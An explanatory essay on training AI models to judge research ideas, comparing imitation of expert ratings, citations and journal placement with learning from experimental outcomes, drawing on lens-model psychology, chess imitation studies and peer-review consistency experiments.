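# Teaching AI research judgment: imitating expert scientists or learning from experimental results

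## What research taste is and the two ways to teach it

Research taste is the ability to judge, before the results are in, which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. A laboratory with thirty proposed experiments and money for three, for example, has to choose based on the proposals alone. It will probably never learn what the other twenty-seven would have produced, which is part of why taste is slow to acquire. Olah (2021) notes in *Research Taste Exercises*, a note of advice for human researchers, that properly testing an idea often takes months, so researchers get feedback on their own taste only a few times a year.

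Writers define research taste differently. For Olah, it is roughly the choice of good problems. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of AI systems' experimental judgment, also includes designing experiments and interpreting their results, but excludes implementation, meaning writing code, debugging and running experiments. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. These definitions matter because a group that defines taste by impact will tend to measure it with citations, while a group that defines it by good experiments will tend to run experiments.

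AI has made the question more pressing. As Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, automated research systems can produce hundreds of candidate ideas for a single goal, which is too many to test them all. Developers can teach a model to choose among them in two ways. Expert imitation trains the model to predict or reproduce the judgments of researchers, singly or as a community. Outcome-based training uses experimental results. In the laboratory above, the imitator learns which three proposals the senior scientists would pick, while the outcome-trained model learns from the results of experiments that somebody ran.

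### Judges, generators and rewards

Two kinds of model recur in this work: judges, which score or compare research ideas, and idea generators, which propose them. A judge is called a reward model when its scores are used as the reward for training another model.

The simplest way to build a judge is supervised fine-tuning, which shows a model many examples with their correct labels and adjusts it until it produces those labels. Reinforcement learning works differently. The model produces outputs of its own, each output receives a reward, and training makes the higher-rewarded outputs more likely. A common version here is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network that estimates how much reward to expect.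 GRPO does without that network and compares each output with others that the model wrote for the same prompt. If output *i* in a group earns reward *r_i*, its advantage is

*A_i* = (*r_i* − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training then raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest.

Suppose a judge answers the same question eight times and picks the correct paper twice. The two correct answers earn 1 and the six wrong ones earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, their rewards are equal and the group contributes nothing to the update. To keep training stable, a clipping rule limits how much any one output can change the model, and a penalty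 discourages the model from drifting far from a fixed reference version of itself. With Tong and colleagues' settings, an output that has already become 1.25 times as likely earns no further credit under the clipping rule.

An idea generator is harder to reward because a new idea has no label to match. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a separate reward model on each researcher's ratings and use it to score eight ideas per request, with deductions for faults such as poor feasibility. Tong and colleagues instead use a round-robin tournament in which their judge compares every pair of ideas in a group, and an idea's reward is the share of its matches that it wins. An idea that beats seven poor rivals therefore earns the same reward as one that beats seven good ones.

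GRPO works with either way of teaching taste, because the reward can come from a predictor of approval or from a measured result. A reward that a program can check may still be based on approval. For example, Tong and colleagues' judge earns a point when it picks the more cited of two papers. A program can verify the pick, but the reward still measures agreement with other researchers' citing habits.

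### From a rating to an experiment

The signals available for training form a rough scale from judgment to outcome.

| Training signal | What it measures | Usual wait for a new idea |
|---|---|---|
| One researcher's rating | How much that person likes the idea | Minutes |
| A panel's rating | The average opinion of several reviewers | Weeks to months |
| Journal placement | Whether editors and reviewers let the work in, and at what level of prestige | Months to years |
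| Citations | How often later authors refer to the work | Years |
| Published benchmark result | Which method scored higher on a shared test | Months to years, since somebody must do the work and publish it |
| Experiment run for the purpose | What the idea produced under a set budget | Hours to days in much of machine learning, often far longer elsewhere |

At the judgment end, the two PhD researchers in Gu and colleagues' project each rated 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2 by how much they liked them, so each set of ratings records one person's preferences. Averaging ratings from several people reduces the influence of personal quirks. One example is the mean reviewer rating of a submission to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, although those reviewers judge a finished paper rather than a proposal.

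The same complication affects journal placement. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) sorted journals into four tiers of prestige and trained models to predict an article's tier from a short pitch containing only its research question and theoretical framing. But the editors who accepted the articles had also read the methods and findings, so the label is a judgment that partly reflects the results. The label is also coarse, because a weak article in a top journal gets the same tier as a strong one.

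Citation counts reflect a collective judgment, but they are the signal most easily mistaken for an experimental result because they are numbers and arrive long after the experiment. A citation records that a later author chose to mention a paper, whether to build on it, compare against it or dispute it, so a high count doesn't establish that the experiment worked or that the finding was true. Tong and colleagues, whose judge learns from citations, call the count a community verdict. To make the verdict fairer, they pair papers from the same subfield and period, and keep a training pair only if the counts differ by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the larger one. Gong and colleagues object that citations still depend on the prestige of the venue and on authors' networks, and that reviewers don't see them when deciding. They prefer journal placement, which is also a human judgment, because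 it captures the gatekeeping decision itself.

Published benchmark results provide labels based on measurement. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) take two methods tested in the same paper, such as two techniques for getting past a chatbot's safeguards, and label the one that did better on more of the benchmarks as the winner. Mule and colleagues draw 11,488 such pairs from public leaderboards. Reviewers' enthusiasm can still affect which comparisons are published, though not which method won.

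Running the experiment on purpose removes that filter. In Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, the model under test proposes experiments and a separate coding agent runs them on a single H100 (an Nvidia data-centre chip). The attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of real time. The benchmark is meant to test models, but a developer can also use such results in training as an execution reward.

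The waits in the table apply to new ideas. The record for old ideas already exists, and learning from it takes little compute. Gong and colleagues needed about eight hours on one of Nvidia's older A100 chips to train their largest locally trained judge for one field. A single attempt in Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark can use five times as many hours on a faster chip. This difference in compute explains much of the appeal of imitation, whether or not experts are right.

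### How to read an accuracy figure

Most studies of judges report pairwise accuracy, which is how often the judge picks the option in a pair that the label marks as better. A judge that answers each pair once by guessing at random would score 50% on average.

Many language models favour whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second, regardless of content. Wen and colleagues and Tong and colleagues therefore present every pair in both orders and give credit only if the model picks the right idea both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25% on average, and always naming the first option would score zero. One untrained model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 5.3% on Tong and colleagues' main test, mostly because its answers changed with the order, not because it preferred the worse paper.

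Under the two-order rule, a judge with no relevant knowledge can score anywhere from 0 to 50%, depending on how consistent it is. It scores 50% if it makes the same arbitrary choice in both orders, so 25% can't simply replace 50% as the chance level. Wen and colleagues state that untrained frontier models did no better than random guessing, but GPT-4.1's accuracy of about 52% under this rule isn't enough to establish that. The score is at chance if the model was perfectly consistent. But if it gave consistent answers on, say, only 70% of pairs, it was right on about three quarters of those, which is better than chance.

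Comparisons between people and models need the same care. Wen and colleagues' human experts gave one answer per pair, after an average of nine minutes' thought, so guessing would have scored 50%, but the stricter rule applied to the AI they competed against. Other papers use different scoring rules. Gu and colleagues leave out pairs that the researcher rated equally and count a predicted tie as an error. Gong and colleagues also have a chance level of 25%, but because their models choose among four tiers. Mule and colleagues report 20% for an untrained model. Inconsistent or unusable answers seem a more likely explanation than guessing once per pair, which would almost never score that low over hundreds of pairs.

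### Stored judgment or experience

The case for imitation starts from the claim that taste is already on record. Gong and colleagues make this claim most directly, writing that taste "was always being deposited in the institutional record". They note that institutions sort work into tiers with some consistency over decades, even though individual reviewers hardly agree (across 48 studies, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They argue that this is because a field's standards are tacit. In their view, no member can write all the standards down, so a list of criteria in a prompt conveys little, while thousands of past decisions convey a good deal. Tong and colleagues similarly cite the philosopher David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges.

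Another, more modest argument doesn't require the experts to be especially good. Olah recommends that researchers ask a mentor to rate their ideas from 1 to 10. The rating is worse evidence than a finished project, but a student can collect orders of magnitude more of it. Anyone training a model can likewise accept weaker evidence in exchange for much more of it.

Averaging many judgments removes the errors that reviewers make independently but not the errors they share, which are largely what the opposing position is about. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, argue that human data is approaching its limit in mathematics, coding and science, and that imitation alone probably can't produce superhuman ability in many important areas. They give the example of an expert assessing an experiment suggested by an AI scientist.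 They call this prejudgement because the expert rates the proposal without seeing its consequences, and they think it usually imposes an "impenetrable ceiling" because the system can't discover a strategy that its raters undervalue. They suggest that a model trained on the expert answers of a thousand years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained on those of three hundred years ago in Newtonian terms. People moved beyond both ways of thinking by running experiments.

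Their best evidence comes from AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes formal mathematical proofs. It started with about a hundred thousand human proofs, then generated a hundred million more using feedback from a proof checker. This supports the claim that experience can take a system well beyond its human data. It is weaker evidence about research in general, because a proof checker gives fast, exact feedback and most experiments give slow, inexact feedback. AlphaProof also shows that the experience position still relies on human knowledge, since the system started with human proofs.

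A related argument, common on AI forums, holds that taste is a set of rules of thumb learned by watching experiments succeed and fail in a particular field. A model could learn many of the existing rules from textbooks, research logs and interviews, but this may be a one-time gain, because the old rules apply less well as the field changes and somebody has to run new experiments to replace them. How fast the rules go out of date is an open question, and probably varies a lot between fields. If they go out of date slowly, imitation could remain useful for a long time.

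Silver and Sutton count a human report as grounded, meaning tied to real consequences, when the person has experienced the result. Someone who has eaten a cake, for example, provides a different kind of evidence from an expert who has read the recipe. Citations are harder to classify. They are a real consequence of publishing, so an agent whose only goal was to be cited could treat them as an outcome. But for an agent trying to find out whether an experiment worked, they are still other people's opinions.

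Someone also has to decide which outcome to measure. Silver and Sutton imagine an agent that searches for a stronger material and takes its reward from properties such as tensile strength. That works once someone has decided to look for a stronger material. They propose that users set the goal and correct the choice of measurements during training, so the method still relies on human judgment. If the laboratory's thirty proposals each address a different question, deciding what would count as a good result for each may be the harder part of choosing three.

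## Formal models of when a copy of an expert beats the expert

Silver and Sutton argue that human prejudgement imposes a ceiling, but their argument leaves open how high that ceiling is. A copy of an expert can sometimes do better than the expert. In the 1960s, psychologists began replacing experts with simple formulas that imitated them, and the formulas often predicted better than the experts did.

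### Shared bias and personal noise

Suppose that several experts score a set of research ideas. The score that expert *j* gives to idea *i* has three parts:

*score_ij* = *q_i* + *b_i* + *n_ij*

Here *q_i* is the idea's true quality, or how well it would turn out if somebody pursued it. The shared bias *b_i* is how much these experts as a group overrate or underrate the idea, perhaps because its topic is in fashion. The personal noise *n_ij* is error specific to one expert or one occasion, caused for example by a dislike of a method or a bad night's sleep, and it averages zero across the group.

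A model trained on many such scores with squared-error loss learns to predict the average score for ideas with given features. Noise unrelated to those features averages out, so the prediction approaches *q* + *b*. The bias remains because the scores don't distinguish it from quality. An idea that experts like because it is fashionable gets the same score as one they like because it is good.

Suppose the three parts are independent, with a variance of 1 for quality, 0.5 for bias and 1.5 for noise. One expert's scores then have a correlation of 1/√3, or about 0.58, with true quality. The average of ten experts reaches 0.78. A model trained on unlimited scores from the group reaches about 0.82, if the text of each idea contains enough information to predict both quality and bias.

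### The lens model

This decomposition doesn't show how an expert turns evidence into a judgment. The lens model, which comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik, does. It starts with cues, which are the pieces of information available about each case. For a research proposal, they might include the cost, the size of an effect in a pilot experiment and the number of earlier failures. One linear regression predicts the expert's judgments from the cues, and another predicts the actual outcomes from the same cues. The lens model equation, in a form published in 1964, combines the two:

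*r_a* = *G*·*R_e*·*R_s* + *C*·√(1 − *R_e*²)·√(1 − *R_s*²)

- *r_a* is the expert's validity, the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcomes.
- *G* is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high when the expert weights the cues in roughly the way that the outcomes require.
- *R_e* is the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear prediction of them, so it measures how predictable the outcomes are from the cues.
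- *R_s* is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the best linear prediction of them. Inconsistency lowers it, and so does any use of information outside the list of cues.
- *C* is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive when the expert knows something useful that a weighted sum of the cues misses.

The equation follows from scaling the judgments and the outcomes to variance 1 and splitting each into a linear prediction from the cues and a residual. The predictions have standard deviations *R_s* and *R_e* and a correlation of *G*, so they contribute *G*·*R_e*·*R_s* to the correlation between judgments and outcomes. The residuals have standard deviations √(1 − *R_s*²) and √(1 − *R_e*²) and a correlation of *C*, so they contribute *C*·√(1 − *R_e*²)·√(1 − *R_s*²). There are no cross terms because regression residuals don't correlate with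 the cues.

A linear copy keeps the expert's weights and discards the residual. The copy's covariance with the outcomes is *G*·*R_e*·*R_s*, and dividing by its standard deviation, *R_s*, gives a validity of *G*·*R_e*. A linear model trained on unlimited outcomes finds the best weights, so its validity is *R_e*.

An expert with *G* = 0.8, *R_e* = *R_s* = 0.7 and *C* = 0 has a validity of 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.39. The copy's validity is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the outcome-trained model's is 0.70. The copy closes a little over half of the gap between the expert and the outcome-trained model by applying the expert's rule consistently. The rest of the gap comes from the expert's wrong weights, which the copy reproduces. The copy's validity doesn't depend on *R_s*, so an erratic expert yields as good a copy as a steady one with the same weights, given enough judgments to learn from.

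### What the copies achieved

Psychologists call this technique judgmental bootstrapping (unrelated to the statistical resampling method). Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tried it on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, and Goldberg compared the ratings with the patients' actual diagnoses. The clinicians' average validity was 0.28 and the copies' was 0.31. Of the 29 copies, 86% beat the clinician they came from. When Goldberg built each copy from only a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, copies still beat their clinicians 72% of the time. The best linear fit to the diagnoses had a validity of 0.46.

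The gain from copying was small, and the lens model helps to explain why. Goldberg's averages imply that consistency alone raised the copies' correlation with the outcome by about 0.07. But nearly 0.05 of that was lost because the clinicians had some valid judgment that a linear rule couldn't express.

Averaging the clinicians' ratings worked better than copying them individually. The mean rating of all 29 had a validity of 0.35, and a model of that mean did slightly worse, at 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the noise. The best single clinician reached 0.39 and the best copy 0.43, so copying the right person would have beaten the panel. However, Goldberg found no dependable way to identify that person without the diagnoses, and neither consistency nor agreement with the panel reliably did so. A laboratory that wants to train a model on its best scientist's taste has the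 same problem, since it needs some record of results to know who that scientist is.

Another early test, from 1971, concerned admissions to a graduate programme in psychology at the University of Oregon. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports that the admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students. A linear copy of the committee reached 0.25, and a regression fitted to the later ratings reached 0.38 on students not used to fit it. The evidence is thin because the committee's figure rests on only 23 of the 111 students. The outcome was also faculty opinion, which is closer to a panel's rating than to an experimental result.

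Dawes at first thought that copies beat experts because they extract valid principles that the experts apply inconsistently. He then had an assistant build models with random weights, keeping only the direction of each cue (for example, higher test scores count in an applicant's favour). In the admissions data these models averaged 0.39, well above the copy, and equal weights reached 0.48. Random weights beat or roughly matched the copies in four of five datasets. Dawes withdrew his explanation in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972).

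So a copy can beat an expert without having captured anything subtle about the expert's judgment. What the experts mainly supplied in these studies was the list of cues and the direction in which each one pointed. One of Dawes's examples makes this vivid. Doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features that the same doctors had coded did predict survival. I would expect

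 random weights to do worse on research proposals, where a trait such as ambition can count in favour of a cheap project and against an expensive one.

Later reviews found the same modest advantage across many tasks. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that copying improves judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected results from 259 task settings in 78 papers. The average validity was 0.55 for people and 0.64 for their copies, and the average *R_e* was 0.79. (The version published in 2008 covers 249 settings.) They calculated the copies' validity from the lens model equation instead of testing the copies on new cases, which probably overstates it somewhat. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, notes that many studies found that the copies'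 predictions were similar to the experts' own.

### When the copy loses

By the lens model equation, the expert beats the copy when

*C*·√(1 − *R_e*²)·√(1 − *R_s*²) > *G*·*R_e*·(1 − *R_s*)

The expert beats the copy when the useful knowledge the copy lacks improves the expert's judgments more than inconsistency worsens them. In the worked case above, that requires *C* to exceed about 0.33. Above about 0.60, the expert also beats the outcome-trained model, because training on results can't supply information that the model never receives.

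Karelaia and Hogarth found signs of this pattern. *C* averaged 0.17 in settings with expert participants and 0.03 in those with novices. The copy's advantage was smaller when people had more expertise and when they had to find or infer the cues themselves. These comparisons between settings are less certain than the overall averages. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* argues that earlier reviews didn't correct for measurement error and similar problems, so their conclusions about what makes copying work better or worse may be wrong.

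In 1979, Dawes knew of only one published study in which copies of experts failed to beat the experts. In that study, 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and their copies 72%. But several of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, and when Goldberg rescaled them before building the copies, 72% of the copies beat their officers. Whether a copy beats its expert can therefore depend on the form of its inputs.

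Most of these studies gave the person and the model the same information, which is rarely the case when judging research. Gong and colleagues' models, for example, receive only a short pitch. A senior scientist choosing among a laboratory's thirty proposals may also remember that a similar experiment failed two years ago, or know that the student behind one proposal is unusually good with the equipment.

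A language model can learn exceptions and interactions as well as fixed weights, so it should lose less of the expert's valid judgment than a linear copy does. But with the same information and unlimited data, even a better copy can't outperform a model trained on outcomes. That model would learn the average outcome for each kind of case, and no predictor can have a higher correlation with the outcomes. A copy can predict better only when outcomes are few or noisy, as they usually are in research.

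### Imitation as a majority vote

The lens model describes judges. A model that generates ideas by imitating experts can do better or worse than the average expert, depending on how it chooses among the answers it has learned. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studies when a model that only imitates can beat every expert in its training data.

They first proved that plain imitation can't do it. If *k* experts contribute equally to the data, a perfect imitator gives answer *y* to problem *x* with probability

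*f̄*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ *f_i*(*y*|*x*)

where *f_i*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that expert *i* gives that answer. The imitator's expected reward is then the average of the experts' rewards, and an average can't exceed the best of its members.

The result changes when the model samples at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, and near zero the model almost always gives its most likely answer. Choosing answers this way amounts to taking a vote among the experts. Zhang and colleagues proved that the model beats the best expert at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always giving the vote's winning answer would.

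If players in a chess position find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise choose evenly among six bad moves, plain imitation also finds the best move 40% of the time, while low-temperature imitation finds it every time. But if half of the players make the same tempting blunder, low-temperature imitation makes it every time and does worse than a typical player.

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on records of online chess games. Each model saw only the moves and results of games between players below a certain rating, and had to predict the next move. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass them.

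The suggested explanation is the diversity of players' moves. A player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes scattered mistakes, so voting recovers the stronger player's moves, but a 1500 player apparently doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. Players' choices in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits, which is consistent with this explanation. Most of the improvement also came from a small share of positions, which fits the idea that voting mainly removes occasional blunders.

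A gain of up to 500 rating points from imitation alone is large, but the same method gained nothing at a rating of 1500, which is far below master level. Chess programs that learned from the results of their own games went well past the best humans, but they also had other advantages, such as searching ahead, so the difference can't be attributed to the learning method alone. Zhang and colleagues write that their result is not evidence that a model can produce solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

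### Three routes past the best expert

Voting is only one way for an imitator to surpass its sources. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three: averaging out errors, selecting among specialists and combining their knowledge. They tested each by training language models on text about a network of fictional facts, written by simulated experts who got some of the facts wrong.

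**Averaging out errors** requires experts who cover the same questions and make independent mistakes. With 100 simulated experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero. The wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives, so the correct answer usually won with 20% of the vote.

Research judgments meet this condition only in part. Reviewers disagree a great deal, so there is plenty of noise to remove. But a comparison of two ideas has only one wrong answer, so all mistaken votes go to it instead of scattering. If each reviewer independently has a 60% chance of picking the better idea, a majority of 11 reviewers is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But a larger panel also makes a small shared bias more damaging on the pairs it affects. If the bias lowers each reviewer's chance to 45% on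 a pair, a majority of 101 is right only about 16% of the time.

**Selecting among specialists** can work even when most people share a misconception, as long as those who know better speak up more on the topics they know. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues show that surpassing both requires

E[(*r_x*(*f_a*) − *r_x*(*f_b*))·(*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*))] > 0

Here *r_x*(*f_a*) is expert *a*'s expected reward on question *x*, and *g*(*a*|*x*) is the probability that an answer to *x* in the training data came from *a*. The condition requires that, on average, the better expert on a question also answers it more often. In the experiments, models reached near-perfect accuracy even when each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

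Established fields probably satisfy this condition fairly well, because editors try to send papers to specialists. The condition seems much less likely to hold for new directions, where nobody is a specialist yet and the people who volunteer opinions may be the enthusiasts. Selection also can't remove a bias that the specialists share.

**Combining knowledge** is needed for questions that no single expert can answer. Abreu and colleagues trained models on examples that chained two facts known to the same expert, then tested them on chains of facts known to different experts. Accuracy was 34%, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut, and more varied phrasing in the training text raised it to 37%. When the model could write out the intermediate step, accuracy exceeded 60%.

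Many good research ideas bring a method from one field to a problem in another, and a model that has read both literatures could notice a match that no individual would. Judging whether the match is worth pursuing is harder than judging whether two facts connect. Combining knowledge this way requires that what different experts know fits a common structure and that the training data contains enough examples of successful combination. This is plausible for research taste, but these experiments don't test it. Abreu and colleagues also leave out what they call skill discovery, which would presumably include finding a new principle that no expert holds.

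### Strong models with weak teachers

In the 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI began a related line of work by training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The strong models consistently outperformed their teachers. When GPT-4 was trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, with an extra loss term that rewarded confidence in its own answers, it performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The strong models probably did better than their teachers because they already had much of the relevant knowledge, and the labels mainly showed them which task to perform.

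Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task in that study most like research taste. Simply training a strong model on the teacher's weak labels recovered only about a tenth of the performance gap between the teacher and a strong model trained on correct labels.

Later theory helps to explain when the student improves on the teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved the following for squared error:

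student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

The result assumes that the student can represent the true rule, and that it can represent any blend of two rules it can represent individually. The student gains to the extent that it fails to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Random mistakes are hard to reproduce, but a preference for fashionable topics is easy to copy because a model can recognise a fashionable topic from a few words, so the theorem does not guarantee a gain in that case. Burns and colleagues raised a similar worry about their own experiment, noting that future models will have read a great deal of human writing and may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated those of a small model.

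### Four different limits

"Human judgment" can refer to one expert, a panel or a whole research community, and a copy of each has a different limit. We can show this by splitting the variances in the earlier example further. We assume that the 1.5 for personal noise consists of 1.0 for variation from one occasion to the next and 0.5 for an expert's lasting quirks. We also assume that the 0.5 for shared bias consists of 0.2 for bias peculiar to the panel and 0.3 for bias common to the whole field. With unlimited data, and proposals that contain all the relevant information, the limits are as follows.

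| Source of the training signal | Errors that remain | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | The expert's quirks, the panel's bias and the field's bias | 0.71 |
| A large panel | The panel's bias and the field's bias | 0.82 |
| The whole community | The field's bias | 0.88 |
| Outcomes | None from human judgment | 1.00 |

A single expert's raw scores would reach 0.58, which is below even the lowest of these limits. The exact figures depend on the invented variances, but the order follows from which errors each signal averages away. The order can change if the single expert is exceptional, as Goldberg's best clinician was, or if a panel's specialists lack a bias that the rest of the field shares.

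The single-expert limit applies to Gu and colleagues' models, each trained on one researcher's ratings. Something close to the panel limit applies to a model trained on average conference scores, and the community limit applies to one trained on citations or journal placement. The ceiling Silver and Sutton describe is the community limit, since their examples concern beliefs that nearly everyone in a period held.

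The outcome limit is 1.00 only because the example assumes that proposals contain everything that determines how an idea turns out. In practice they don't, so *R_e* is below 1. Two equally promising proposals can end differently because of a contaminated sample or a bug, and neither a copy of the experts nor a model trained on results can predict that from the proposals.

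## Expert judgments of research compared with later results

Conference organisers can measure the noise in expert judgment by sending the same papers to two committees. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has done this twice, and both times each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

### How far reviewers agree

In the first experiment, in 2014, two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other accepted 44, but only 22 of these were accepted by both.

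*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger repeat of the experiment in 2021. Two committees reviewed the same 882 papers, and the reviewers didn't know about the duplication. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with the 35% expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. On 24 papers, the members of each committee agreed with one another, but the two committees reached opposite decisions.

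The two committees agreed least about which papers to highlight. They picked 29 and 25 papers for talks or other special attention, and only three papers were on both lists, barely more than expected by chance. Those choices also depend on what will interest a broad audience, so they may be more subjective than ordinary scores. But a laboratory choosing three proposals out of thirty makes a similar kind of choice.

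The average scores of the two committees in 2021 had a correlation of 0.59. Nearly every paper had at least three reviewers. If each committee's average came from three independent reviewers, the correlation between two individual reviewers would be only about 0.32, which means about two thirds of the variation in one reviewer's scores is specific to that reviewer or occasion. Even a model without any of this noise would have a correlation of only about 0.77 with an actual committee's average scores, so a judge that has learned everything the reviewers have in common can still look mediocre when tested against noisy labels.

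Cortes and Lawrence estimated the noise differently, by splitting each score into a part common to all reviewers, the reviewer's general leniency and the reviewer's particular opinion of the paper. After they removed leniency, the common part and the particular opinion each accounted for about half of the variance. This estimate probably overstates how much reviewers agree, because it implies a correlation of about 0.75 between the average scores of two three-person committees, and the observed correlation in 2014 was 0.55.

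Reviewers also disagree outside machine learning. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues (2025) had two groups of reviewers score 530 submissions to an academic conference, with only one group seeing the authors' names. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same in both groups. In *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, Pleskac says that variability between reviewers was by far the strongest effect, whether or not they saw the names.

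Even high agreement wouldn't prove that reviewers were right. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that accepted papers by their number of references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. Later results are needed to tell whether reviewers agreed because of a paper's quality or because they shared a bias.

### Whether better scores precede better results

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the submissions. Among the 414 accepted papers, quality scores had a correlation of 0.05 with citations (on a logarithmic scale), indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. Reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones, though the narrower range of scores among accepted papers would lower the correlation anyway. The most cited rejected paper had more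 citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Reviewers were also asked whether each paper might have a major impact, and their answers predicted citations slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16 among accepted papers. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this confidence reflects how clearly a paper is written. If so, a judge trained to predict citations may learn to reward clear writing, which helps readers but is weak evidence of whether an experiment is worth running.

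Grant reviews are closer to research taste because panels score a proposal before the applicants do most of the work. The largest body of evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which gives each application a percentile score, where lower is better. Among 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, those with scores one standard deviation (about 10 points) worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 22% fewer papers in the most cited 0.1%. These figures compare grants from the same panel and year, and adjust for the applicant's publication record, earlier grants and institution. Without the adjustments for the applicant, the difference in citations was about 20%. Most of the difference remains after those adjustments, which suggests that panels notice something about the proposal that they couldn't get from the applicant's CV.

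Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these grants, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. They also calculated a statistic similar to pairwise accuracy, which compares a grant from the more cited half with one from the less cited half. The more cited grant had the better score 54% of the time, counting ties as half. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations at all. Two earlier studies, of more than 400 grants at one NIH institute and 1,492 at another, had found no correlation between scores and productivity.

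These results conflict less than they appear to. Citations are extremely unevenly distributed (the median NIH grant received 116 and the mean was 291), so a 15% difference in the average is compatible with near-chance accuracy in comparing individual pairs of grants. Both analyses also found the clearest differences among the very best scores. Fang and colleagues found that grants scoring 2 or better earned more citations than the rest, while those scoring between 3 and 20 were nearly indistinguishable. A signal this weak could still help train a model on a hundred thousand examples, but it is much less useful to someone choosing between two good proposals.

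Both analyses leave out the proposals that the NIH rejected, so they can't measure how well panels screen out bad ideas. They also measure success mostly by publications and citations, which don't establish whether an experiment worked, so the low accuracy may partly reflect the choice of measure.

### Famous names

The clearest evidence of a shared bias comes from experiments that change only the author's name on a paper. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, asked more than 3,300 researchers to review the same finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name on the manuscript, some saw only Inoua's and some saw neither.

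Among reviewers whose invitation hadn't named an author, 65% recommended rejection when they saw Inoua's name, 48% when they saw no name and 23% when they saw Smith's. Smith's name also improved ratings of whether the information was new and whether the evidence supported the conclusions. All of these reviewers had the same manuscript in front of them, though it isn't necessarily irrational to also consider an eminent author's record, which is some evidence of quality.

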